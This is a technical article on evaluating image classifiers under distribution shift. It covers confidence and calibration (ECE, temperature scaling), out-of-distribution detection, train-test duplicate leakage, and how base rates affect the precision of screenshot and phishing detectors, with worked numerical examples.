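Running a detector of generated images on screenshots is probably more like moving a classifier to new hospitals, with their own stains and scanners, than like testing it on a second batch of Flickr photographs. It would therefore be wrong to infer from ImageNetV2 that the detector with the best test score will also do best on screenshots. The linear relationship between old and new scores in ImageNetV2 is more likely to hold for classifiers of everyday objects, which depend less on faint pixel traces.

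Classifiers that score higher on the source dataset can even score lower on shifted images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers added wrong labels to two image datasets that also contained shortcuts. With few wrong labels, classifiers that did better on the source also did better on the shifted images, but with many, they did worse. On satellite images, the usual pattern held if training stopped before the classifiers had fitted all the wrong labels. Datasets with labels taken from search terms, such as the Pinterest memes, may be at risk of the same reversal, though the amount of error needed probably varies by dataset.

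A high R² is also less helpful for choosing between classifiers with similar accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, and a line can fit very well across so wide a range even if it is little use for comparing two classifiers half a point apart. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a 2023 study by Jordan that compared training runs differing only in their seed. The runs' results on one set of test data had a correlation of just 3.1% with their results on another.

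Predicting a classifier's accuracy on the target collection requires knowing the line's slope and height, not just that the line exists. Finding these usually takes labelled target images, although some methods estimate them from how often classifiers agree with one another.

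## What confidence scores mean on unfamiliar images

Labelled target images are expensive, so many users rely instead on a classifier's confidence in each prediction. The classifier computes this confidence from the same score as the prediction, without separately checking whether the image resembles anything in the source dataset. Even a confidence of 0.99 therefore does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

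### Confidence grows with distance from the boundary

With two classes and a threshold of 0, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)), where z is the score. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 give confidences of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998, regardless of which image produced them. The size of the score is proportional to the image's distance from the decision boundary, so confidence depends only on that distance.

Suppose the classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1) and b = −0.5, was trained on source images whose two features both lie between 0 and 1. Source images then score between −1.5 and 1.5, and the classifier's confidence on them never exceeds 0.82. If a screenshot full of sharp-edged text has features (3, 0.5), its score is 6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993, higher than for any image the classifier was trained on.

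An unfamiliar image can also fall near the boundary and get a confidence close to 0.5, so confidence on screenshots may go up or down depending on which way their features move. The same applies with more than two classes. In the earlier example, the login page from an unlisted company got a probability of 0.84, the same as a genuine match.

### Near-certainty far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that gives a reason to expect high confidence far from the source images. The theorem applies to ReLU networks, a very common type in which each unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the same units have positive inputs, so the scores are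 a linear function of the network's input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class.

The theorem requires that V never has two identical rows, which should hold for practically any normally trained network. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k whose predicted probability on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows.

The proof follows the scaled input outwards in a straight line. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some point the line stays in one of them for good. From there on, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is

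α (V_k − V_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

where V_k is the row for class k. The gap grows in proportion to α, and the softmax formula turns a growing gap into near-certainty. If two classes have a gap of 0.4α + 0.1, for example, the probability of the leading class is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.89 at α = 5 and 0.9997 at α = 20. Dividing the scores by a constant only slows this down.

Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores fall to zero with distance from the training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem also doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features to a standard size and so keeps the scores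 within fixed limits. Those limits can still allow very high confidence, since with two classes, a gap of 10 between their scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.99995.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees arbitrarily high confidence only if inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to screenshots, which lie within the same range of pixel values as the source images. It explains why a network's confidence has no built-in tendency to fall on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't be used to predict the confidence on a particular screenshot.

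### Measuring calibration error

To measure how far a classifier is from being well calibrated, researchers sort its predictions into groups by confidence (usually 15) and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of the group that is correct and conf_b is its average confidence. Suppose a classifier's predictions for 1,000 screenshots fall into two groups:

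| Screenshots | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.97 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.114 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.114 + 0.040 = 0.154. This equals the overall mean confidence (0.862) minus the overall accuracy (0.708) because both groups are over-confident. If the second group had been 85% correct, it would have been under-confident. The overall difference would have shrunk to 0.054, while the ECE would have risen to 0.174.

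A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 30% of a collection is AI-generated, a program that labels every image "real" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer for each image, then averages these sums over all images. The score is 0 for a perfect classifier and 0.42 for this program. The ECE also depends somewhat on how the researchers choose the groups, especially with few test images.

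### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct calibration after training is temperature scaling. A developer takes labelled source images that the classifier did not train on and divides the classifier's scores for them by one number T, the temperature. For each candidate T, the developer converts the scaled scores to probabilities and averages −log(p) over the images, where p is the probability of the correct label. The developer then keeps the T with the lowest average. If two classes have scores of 6 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the scores to 3 and 0 and lowers the confidence from 0.998 to 0.95. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted class never changes.

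If the images within each group in the example above all had the same confidence, a temperature of 2.5 would lower 0.97 to 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.58, and the ECE would fall from 0.154 to about 0.02. But finding that temperature requires correct labels for the screenshots. If the classifier was already well calibrated on its source dataset, the temperature fitted there would be about 1, and the ECE on the screenshots would stay at 0.154.

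The temperature that best calibrates a classifier can change even if the classifier treats each kind of image as before. Suppose that predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct for 95% of photographs and 70% of screenshots. If 80% of the source images given this confidence are photographs and the rest are screenshots, 90% of the predictions are correct, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated at this level. In a new collection where 80% of such images are screenshots and the rest are photographs, only 75% of the predictions are correct.

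Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) showed in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, calibration carries over if and only if the source and target images given the same confidence have the same average true probability of each class. The two collections can look very different and still meet this condition. In the example, it would hold if predictions for photographs and screenshots were equally accurate at each confidence level.

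Temperature scaling also assumes that each image has one correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of people's answers. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, fitting to the full spread gave a temperature about 1.3 times higher but improved the Brier score by only about 0.003. For pairs of sentences that people interpret differently, it improved the score by 0.079 on average. Hateful memes also depend on words and provoke similar disagreement, so they may be closer to the sentence pairs.

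### How well a source temperature transfers

Three studies from 2026 measured ECE on shifted images before and after temperature scaling. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, covered the widest range of shifts. Dong and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, among other pairs of datasets. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (not the hateful memes paper with the same main title), used 16 pretrained networks. They trained a simple classifier on top of each to sort satellite images, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

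| Test images | Study | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects, same styles as in training | Zhang and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.031 |
| Household objects, a new style of picture | Zhang and colleagues | 0.365 | 0.151 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | Zhang and colleagues | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | Zhang and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| Small photographs with artificial damage | Zhang and colleagues | 0.258 | 0.362 |
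| Satellite images under cloud, severity 3 | Lehmann and colleagues | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| House numbers, after training on handwriting | Dong and colleagues | 0.619 | 0.613 |

The satellite row covers networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images. Temperature scaling helped in four of the seven cases, but even in those, the error on a new style of picture was still about five times as large as on familiar ones. It barely helped with the clouded satellite images. The classifiers were already well calibrated on clear images, with an ECE of about 0.03, so fitting a temperature to those images changed little.

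Temperature scaling made the classifier's confidence scores less reliable on the damaged photographs. The classifier was right on only 24% of them, so the 36-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy was almost certainly over-confidence. The fitted temperature was probably below 1, which raises confidence. That may have been right for the undamaged images, but it increased the over-confidence on the damaged ones.

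Picking the classifier with the best calibration on the source dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 networks by calibration on clear images and again under cloud, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. At cloud severity 3, τ was 0.07, compared with 0.39 when they ranked the networks by accuracy.

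### The 2025 benchmark of calibration methods

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of remedies in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, combining five ways of training with ten ways of correcting the probabilities afterwards. All the shifts were natural, such as new hospitals, different X-ray machines and wildlife cameras in other places. For the shift closest to screenshots, they trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches.

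For a single classifier, the most reliable remedy was a small change to temperature scaling. The researchers added photographs of textures to the labelled source images, about one for every ten, and gave each texture a label split equally among all the classes. Fitting the temperature then also rewards less confident predictions on the textures, which raises the temperature. Calibration on shifted images improved on all eight tasks, although the textures were unrelated to subjects such as mammograms and wild animals. The method did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data and also uses unrelated images.

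The drawback is that the classifier often becomes less well calibrated on the source dataset. Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different method, a Gaussian process, which estimates a range of possible scoring functions instead of just one. It roughly halved the over-confidence under heavy cloud but tripled the expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

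Some training methods discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower value and spreads the remainder over all classes, while entropy regularisation adds a penalty for confident predictions. Combining them gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) under shift before correction on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those tasks, it was half that of ordinary training. But after Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the probabilities of the trained models, no training method was consistently better than another.

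Classifiers built from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. Averaging the probabilities of three classifiers helped further, and worked best under shift when each classifier had its own temperature before averaging. Adding textures often made these averages worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence wherever the classifiers disagree. The resulting advice is to start from pretrained networks and average several with separate temperatures or, with only one classifier, to fit its temperature with some unrelated images.

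Averaging helped less in the satellite study. For one network, it lowered the expected calibration error by 0.026 at cloud severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five simple classifiers that all used the same features, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks. Classifiers that share features are less likely to disagree when those features are misleading.

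### Newer methods aimed at shift

Zhang and colleagues pass some of the training images through the same block-by-block rounding as JPEG compression, so that the network relies less on fine detail. This can make the network under-confident on ordinary source images. So whenever an adjustment g to the network conflicts with the direction c that improves source calibration, the method subtracts the conflicting part, (g · c / ‖c‖²) c.

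On the household objects in a new style, this training lowered the ECE from 0.365 to 0.204. After temperature scaling, the difference was much smaller, with an ECE of 0.151 for ordinary training and 0.139 for the new method. Better calibration can come with lower accuracy. For one pretrained transformer network, the ECE at the new hospital fell from 0.163 to 0.101, but accuracy also fell, from 82% to 76%.

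The approach looks suitable for memes or phishing pages that platforms have recompressed. It seems riskier for detecting AI-generated images, because the filter may remove the traces that detectors rely on.

Dong and colleagues use unlabelled target images during training, adding a penalty whenever source and target images with similar confidence have different estimated class probabilities. On the house numbers, this lowered the ECE of three networks from 0.62, 0.68 and 0.81 to 0.22, 0.37 and 0.38. Calibrating with the correct labels lowered it to about 0.01. The estimated probabilities come from an extra output layer trained on the source images, and that layer may be wrong about screenshots. The method also assumes that the correct label for a given image never changes, so it doesn't account for concept shift.

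### Whether recent models are over-confident

Older neural networks were mostly over-confident, but some recent ones are under-confident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate but under-confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

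On ImageNetV2, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Shift generally lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so for an under-confident network the gap between the two narrows at first. The improvement therefore comes partly from two errors cancelling out, and correcting the under-confidence can make calibration worse on shifted images. Temperature scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged images.

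This pattern disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error rose along with classification error as the images got worse, in both newer and older designs. The researchers suspect that the earlier result came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, not from the design of the networks.

A screenshot classifier is also usually a pretrained network adapted to a smaller, specialised dataset, so over-confidence seems the more likely problem. Nearly all the satellite classifiers became over-confident too. Their average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 15% under the heaviest cloud, where the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. But none of these studies tested screenshots, and a classifier close to its original pretraining could well behave like the ImageNet models.

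### Keeping only the confident predictions

Many users practice selective classification, keeping predictions above some confidence, such as 0.9, and discarding the others or passing them to a person. In the example of 1,000 screenshots, suppose the cutoff keeps 600, with a mean confidence of 0.97. Accuracy is 78% on these, compared with 71% on the full set. The cutoff removes 160 of the 292 mistakes and leaves 132, although a mean confidence of 0.97 would suggest only 18. The confidence scores are far too high, but they are still useful for ranking images by how likely their predictions are to be correct.

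Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of images by confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so the same 600 images come first at any temperature. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling greatly reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) but brought selective classification no closer to the best possible result. Averaging several networks improved the ranking, but confidence became less useful for identifying the easy images as the shift grew stronger.

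Confidence helps identify mistakes when they lie near the decision boundary. If damage weakens all the features, scores move towards the boundary, and the wrong answers tend to have low confidence. But a shortcut can put an image far on the wrong side of the boundary. In the earlier example with a content feature and a format feature, a detector with weights (0, 2) relies on format alone. A compressed screenshot of a generated picture, at (1, −1), scores −2, just like a real photograph from the source dataset. The detector classifies it as real with a confidence of 0.88, the same as for its correct answers, so no confidence cutoff can separate the mistake from the correct answers.

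Lehmann and colleagues tested the effect of dropping the least confident 10% of predictions. This raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the images became more damaged, and for a few networks accuracy fell slightly. The gain shrank partly because dropping so few predictions can't help much when most of them are wrong. If only 15% of predictions are right, dropping a tenth of all predictions can't raise accuracy above 17%.

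The other measure is more informative. It ranks predictions from most to least confident, averages the error rate over every possible share kept from the top, and subtracts the average for a perfect ranking. The table compares the result with the value a random ranking would give, which is calculated from the average accuracy.

| Cloud | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | Excess error, ordered by confidence | Excess error, random order |
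|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Severity 3 | 34% | 4 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Severity 5 | 15% | 2 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The last column is approximate because accuracy varied between networks and datasets. Confidence still seems to have been somewhat useful for ranking predictions, but the share of excess error it removed fell from about three-quarters to half, and then to under a third. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that it is no longer reliable for deciding which predictions to set aside, which seems right for most uses.

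Some methods choose the cutoff to guarantee a maximum error rate among the predictions kept. *ShiftGuard* (2026) provides this guarantee for several methods, but only when the test images come from the same distribution as the labelled images used to set the cutoff, so a cutoff chosen on the source dataset carries no guarantee for screenshots. According to *Know When to Abstain* (2025), research on selective classification has mostly neglected covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes between training and use. The paper proposes ranking predictions by a likelihood ratio (how much more probable an image's measurements are for correct predictions than for wrong ones) and reports better results than existing methods under this shift.

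### Detecting unfamiliar images

Calibration concerns how often predictions at a given confidence are correct. Detecting unfamiliar images, usually called out-of-distribution detection, is a separate task with its own score and errors. The detector can accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one, whatever the classifier's answer. A common measure of detection performance is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

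Some methods for detecting unfamiliar images measure the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest source images, or to the average for each class. The text-heavy screenshot with features (3, 0.5) had a confidence of 0.993, but it is at least 2 units from every source image because their features never exceed 1. Distance also works for the detector that relies on format alone, provided it still computes the content feature, because the generated screenshot at (1, −1) is 2 units from both groups of source images. If the network never learned a content feature, the screenshot would have the same features as the real photographs, and measuring distance wouldn't identify it as unfamiliar either.

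In the satellite study, networks pretrained on satellite images had features that changed less under damage than those of networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. On a scale where 1 means no change in the overall arrangement of the features, they averaged 0.82, against 0.61 for the others. Their accuracy still fell just as much, and they made a larger number of confident mistakes on images whose features had moved more than most. These mistakes made up 14% of all test images, against 6% for the other networks. A distance-based detector might miss some of the damage in such networks. Lehmann and colleagues still consider features a more promising signal than confidence, though they didn't test a detector.

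Other methods build the detection into the classifier. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probabilities on images of random noise, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. Rashid and colleagues added an extra class for unfamiliar images and computed its score from the squares of the features. If an ordinary class scores 2g and the extra class scores 0.1g², the extra class has the higher score once g exceeds 20. Confidence in the ordinary classes therefore can't approach 1 far from the training data. For images closer to the source dataset, such as most screenshots, how well these methods work depends on the unfamiliar images used in training.

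A classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly. Most research on detecting unfamiliar images concerns those that belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a house number given to a classifier of animals. A screenshot of an AI-generated picture, however, does have a correct label. If every image in a collection is a screenshot and the source dataset contained none, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject the entire collection, including any images the classifier labels correctly.

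*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to a newly gathered collection, an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. For each image, the method computes how training on it would adjust the classifier. It removes the images that pull the median adjustment furthest from the average for source images, then trains a detector to tell the removed images from the source dataset. On two standard benchmarks, the detector accepted 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points fewer of the unfamiliar images than an earlier method for mixed collections.

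Abbas and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the share of familiar images that an ideal version of the method would wrongly remove. For a large collection, the limit is about π / (1 − π), where π is the share of images that are unfamiliar. The limit is about 11% if a tenth of the images are unfamiliar, but it reaches 100% if half are, so it guarantees nothing for a collection made up mostly of unfamiliar screenshots.

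## What a held-out test score says about a different collection

If confidence is unreliable on new images, a user may rely instead on the developers' published accuracy. That figure usually comes from a held-out test on a random part of the source dataset, so it estimates accuracy on more images gathered in the same way. A classifier of social media screenshots from 2018 shows how poorly that estimate can predict accuracy on images gathered differently.

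### A screenshot classifier from 2018

Savvas Zannettou and colleagues built the classifier for *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, a study of how memes spread between Twitter, Reddit, 4chan and Gab. They identified memes by comparing images with the galleries of Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia. Those galleries also include screenshots of posts that only comment on a meme. The researchers wanted to remove these screenshots automatically because they could produce false matches.

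The researchers collected 28,821 screenshots from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that each accept only screenshots of one site, from Pinterest boards, and from image datasets on web archives such as the Wayback Machine, and removed misplaced images by hand. For the negative class, they added about 10,000 random images from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/. They trained a small neural network on a random 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%, where it had 91.3% accuracy, 94.3% precision, 93.5% recall and an AUC of 0.96.

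With roughly 7,900 test images, the standard error of the accuracy is only about 0.3 points. But the test measured accuracy on images from the same subreddits, boards, archives and /pol/ threads as the training images. Zannettou and colleagues then ran the classifier on about 707,000 images from Know Your Meme, and they report no test of its accuracy on those images.

Three of the researchers checked the end product by looking at 200 clusters of similar images that had received a meme's name, and judged 89% of the names correct. This check reveals little about the classifier, because the sample included only clusters with names. If the classifier had wrongly discarded a meme from a gallery, the matching cluster might have stayed nameless and never entered the sample.

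### What a random split keeps in both halves

A random split sends images from every source to both the training set and the test set. If Pinterest files tend to be one size and /pol/ files another, that difference appears in both sets, and a classifier that relies on it will do well on the test.

In the 2018 dataset, the source practically determines the label. Every image from Reddit or Pinterest is a screenshot, and the images from /pol/ are the negatives. Even the screenshots of 4chan threads came from other websites. The classifier could therefore have scored well by recognising where a file came from. Nobody has shown that it did, and it could also have recognised screenshots by their appearance, since they do look different from most other pictures. The test score is consistent with both explanations.

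Neural networks can recognise an image's source. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced an experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier guesses which dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three large collections of web images: YFCC, which comes from Flickr; CC, which pairs pictures with captions from across the web; and DataComp, which is drawn from an archive of web pages. Their network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

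Liu and He also drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise which set each training image came from, but they identified the set correctly for only about a third of held-out images, as expected from guessing. The 84.7% accuracy must therefore reflect real differences between the collections.

Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and altered the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. They took this as evidence that the network used more than faint traces of file handling. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it mostly used the images' original size, which a network can still detect after resizing, as with GenImage. They ran several tests on the same three collections:

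| What the program received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 84–87% |
| Images shrunk to 112 pixels, then enlarged to 224 | 68–72% |
| Only the detail that an image loses when shrunk to 224 pixels and enlarged again | 88–89% |
| Content features, grouped without dataset labels | 47% |
| Chance | 33% |

The trained networks also classified meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common image size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.

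This is strong evidence that size matters, but weaker evidence that content doesn't. The detail lost in shrinking includes the outlines of objects. The grouping method picks out the most obvious clusters, which may be people and products even if the datasets also differ in subtler ways. A simple classifier trained on the same kind of content features, but with dataset labels, reached 67%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also reports differences in the objects shown and their shapes. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a random split would hide either kind of difference from the developers of a screenshot classifier.

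A newer screenshot dataset avoids some of these problems. For *Categorizing Social Media Screenshots for Identifying Author Misattribution*, researchers collected 16,620 screenshots of Facebook, Instagram, Truth Social and Twitter posts to train a classifier that tells the platforms apart. They captured most of the screenshots with the same software, in web and mobile versions and in light and dark mode, so the file histories should be similar. The subjects of the posts are less balanced across platforms. The Facebook addresses came from a dataset about one local group, and the light-mode mobile Twitter images include 1,363 screenshots of tweets harassing Kamala Harris. A classifier could learn to associate those subjects with the platforms, which would raise its score on a randomly split test set.

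A stricter test holds back every image from one website. That wouldn't help much with the 2018 dataset, because all its negatives come from one board, leaving no second source on which to measure false positives.

### Copies on both sides of the split

A random split can also put copies of a popular screenshot in both the training set and the test set, as may have happened with the recurring 4chan memes, so that memorising them raises the score. If a share L of the test images have a copy in training, the measured accuracy is

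L · (accuracy on copies) + (1 − L) · (accuracy on new images)

If 40% of the test images are copies of training images, and a classifier gets 98% of the copies and 85% of the new images right, its test accuracy is 90.2%. For a collection with no copies of the training images, 85% would be the better guess, before accounting for any other differences between the collections.

In a more extreme example, *CyberCane* (2026) describes a random split of phishing emails in which 96% of test emails had a rewritten version of the same original in the training set. The detector's recall was 99.1% overall, but 82.1% on the 89 test emails without such a version, compared with 99.7% on the rest.

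Some researchers classify malicious software by turning a program's bytes into a picture. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) measured how many test images in collections of these pictures also appear in the training set. In the four collections where they measured a random 80/20 split, between 33% and 48% of test images had a copy or near-copy in training. For one of the four, they split only the unaltered originals rather than the full set. They found similar overlap in some ready-made splits.

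Larson and Leach then removed the copies from the training sets of seven collections and retrained classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five collections and didn't change significantly on the other two. Removing copies makes a training set smaller, but adding copies didn't improve accuracy, so the smaller size wasn't the reason for the drop. Training and test sets of ordinary photographs overlap less. Larson and Leach cite earlier work that found near-copies of 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, its 100-class counterpart.

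Copies may be more common in one class than in the other. *PhiShark2026* (2026) reports that, among pages outside free hosting services, 33% of phishing pages and 2% of genuine pages had the same screenshot and site icon as a page on another domain. Splitting such data at random would probably inflate recall more than it lowered the measured false positive rate.

Overlap doesn't always inflate the score. For *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues collected photographs of data-centre hardware. A random split would have left 75% of test images with a near-copy in training. These near-copies raised a classifier's accuracy by 3.0 points when a model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 points when people had. A likely reason is that a model makes the same mistake on both copies, so a classifier that has memorised the mistake is marked correct when it repeats it.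 Labels taken from search terms, like those of the Pinterest memes, could have the same weakness.

#### Finding the copies

Comparing files isn't enough to find test images that duplicate training images. In one collection that Larson and Leach audited, no two files were identical, but 14.9% of test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. Even a pixel comparison may miss two people's screenshots of the same post, since their phones show different times and battery levels.

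Researchers detect near-copies with perceptual hashes, which summarise an image's coarse pattern, typically in 64 bits. Larson and Leach count two images as near-copies if their hashes differ in at most 4 bits, and Lobandi and colleagues allow up to 6.

Grouping similar images may work less well for screenshots, because different posts in the same app share a layout. An early version of the hardware grouping, which linked images in chains, merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into one group. Zannettou and colleagues used perceptual hashes to find memes, but some of their clusters contained similar-looking screenshots of posts. They don't mention checking the classifier's dataset for copies.

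*HarmTrace* (2026) keeps near-copies of a meme on the same side of the train-test split but treats a familiar picture with new text as a new meme. This is reasonable if the meaning depends on the text, though a classifier may still do better on pictures that were in its training data.

*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of waste photographs and found that 20 had split the images without grouping related ones, which can put related images in both the training and test sets. Another 9 didn't describe the split. Test images can also overlap with those used to pretrain a network. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) cites overlaps of up to 21.5% between CLIP's training images and standard test sets. Developers of pretrained networks have often concluded that this overlap has little effect on scores.

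### When screenshots become rare

Even if the 2018 classifier learned to recognise real screenshots and its test set contained no copies, its published precision would be misleading for most collections, because 73% of the images in its dataset were screenshots.

Zannettou and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Out of 10,000 images like those in the test, about 7,305 would be screenshots, and at 93.5% recall the classifier would find 6,830 of them. Those would make up 94.3% of the images it flags, so it would also flag 413 of the 2,695 other images, a false positive rate of about 15%. The accuracy would then be 91.1%, close to the published 91.3%. Some of the random /pol/ images may themselves have been screenshots, in which case the real false positive rate was lower.

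The next calculation, which isn't in the paper either, applies the same recall and false positive rate to a collection where 7.4% of images are screenshots, the share Kirk and colleagues reported for memes on Pinterest.

| Per 10,000 images | Like the test set | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 7,305 | 740 |
| Screenshots flagged | 6,830 | 692 |
| Other images | 2,695 | 9,260 |
| Other images flagged | 413 | 1,419 |
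| Share of all images flagged | 72% | 21% |
| Precision | 94% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 85% |

The classifier's error rates for screenshots and for other images are unchanged, but two-thirds of the images it flags as screenshots are now something else. A program that never applied the label "screenshot" would be 92.6% accurate. A higher threshold would probably suit the new collection better, and the AUC of 0.96 suggests that raising it could reduce false positives without missing too many screenshots.

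In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly for phishing pages. Their detectors use a page's code and address instead of a screenshot, but the arithmetic is the same. They drew test sets with different shares of phishing pages from one larger set. The table shows the precision of their best detector when it catches 90% of phishing pages. The last column is predicted from the first row alone, which implies a false positive rate of 0.74%.

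| Share of phishing pages | Measured precision | Predicted precision |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97% | – |
| 5% | 86% | 86% |
| 1% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 11% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 6% |

The prediction works well down to a phishing share of 0.5%. Below that, each test set contains very few phishing pages, so precision varies a lot between sets, and averaging over hundreds of sets may push the figure up. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results in phishing research to unrealistically high base rates. The original test of Phishpedia, for example, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine pages.

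### Correcting a count of screenshots

Researchers often care less about individual images than about how common screenshots are in a collection. The share of images that a classifier flags is a poor estimate of this. In the example, the classifier flags 21% of images, but only 7.4% are screenshots. If the error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the estimate.

Let π be the true share of screenshots, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The flagged share q consists of the screenshots that the classifier catches and the other images that it flags by mistake:

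q = πr + (1 − π)f = f + π(r − f)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to convert the share of people who test positive into an estimate of how many have the disease. In the example, (0.211 − 0.153) / (0.935 − 0.153) gives 0.074, the correct answer.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it hold for the new collection. Suppose the new collection is full of text-heavy memes, and the false positive rate there is 25% instead of 15.3%. The classifier flags 30.1% of the images. A researcher who still uses the old rate gets (0.301 − 0.153) / (0.935 − 0.153), or about 19%, more than double the true share.

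When screenshots are rare, an unnoticed fall in recall distorts the estimate much less than an unnoticed rise in the false positive rate. If recall dropped from 93.5% to 70% and the false positive rate stayed the same, the corrected estimate would be 5.2% instead of 7.4%. Each extra point of false positive rate raises the estimate by (1 − π) / (r − f), or 1.2 points here, and each lost point of recall lowers it by π / (r − f), or 0.09 points. For anyone who can check only one of the two rates on the new collection, the false positive rate is the more useful one to check.

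The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the false positive rate had fallen to 5%, the formula would return a share of about −5%, and the researcher would know that something was wrong. An estimate of 19% is a possible share, so the researcher could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

#### How reliable is the 7.4%?

The 7.4% figure comes from a simple classifier that Kirk and colleagues trained on CLIP features to sort memes into captioned pictures, plain text and screenshots. The same classifier labelled 3.0% of Facebook's memes as screenshots, although that dataset contains only captioned pictures. The researchers attributed this to classification errors.

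If its false positive rate on Pinterest was also 3.0%, the correction gives a true share of 4.5% with perfect recall and 7.7% with 60% recall. The true share could be lower, because Pinterest has many plain-text memes, which are easier to mistake for screenshots than captioned pictures are. At a base rate of 4.5%, the 2018 classifier's precision would be about 22%, not 33%.

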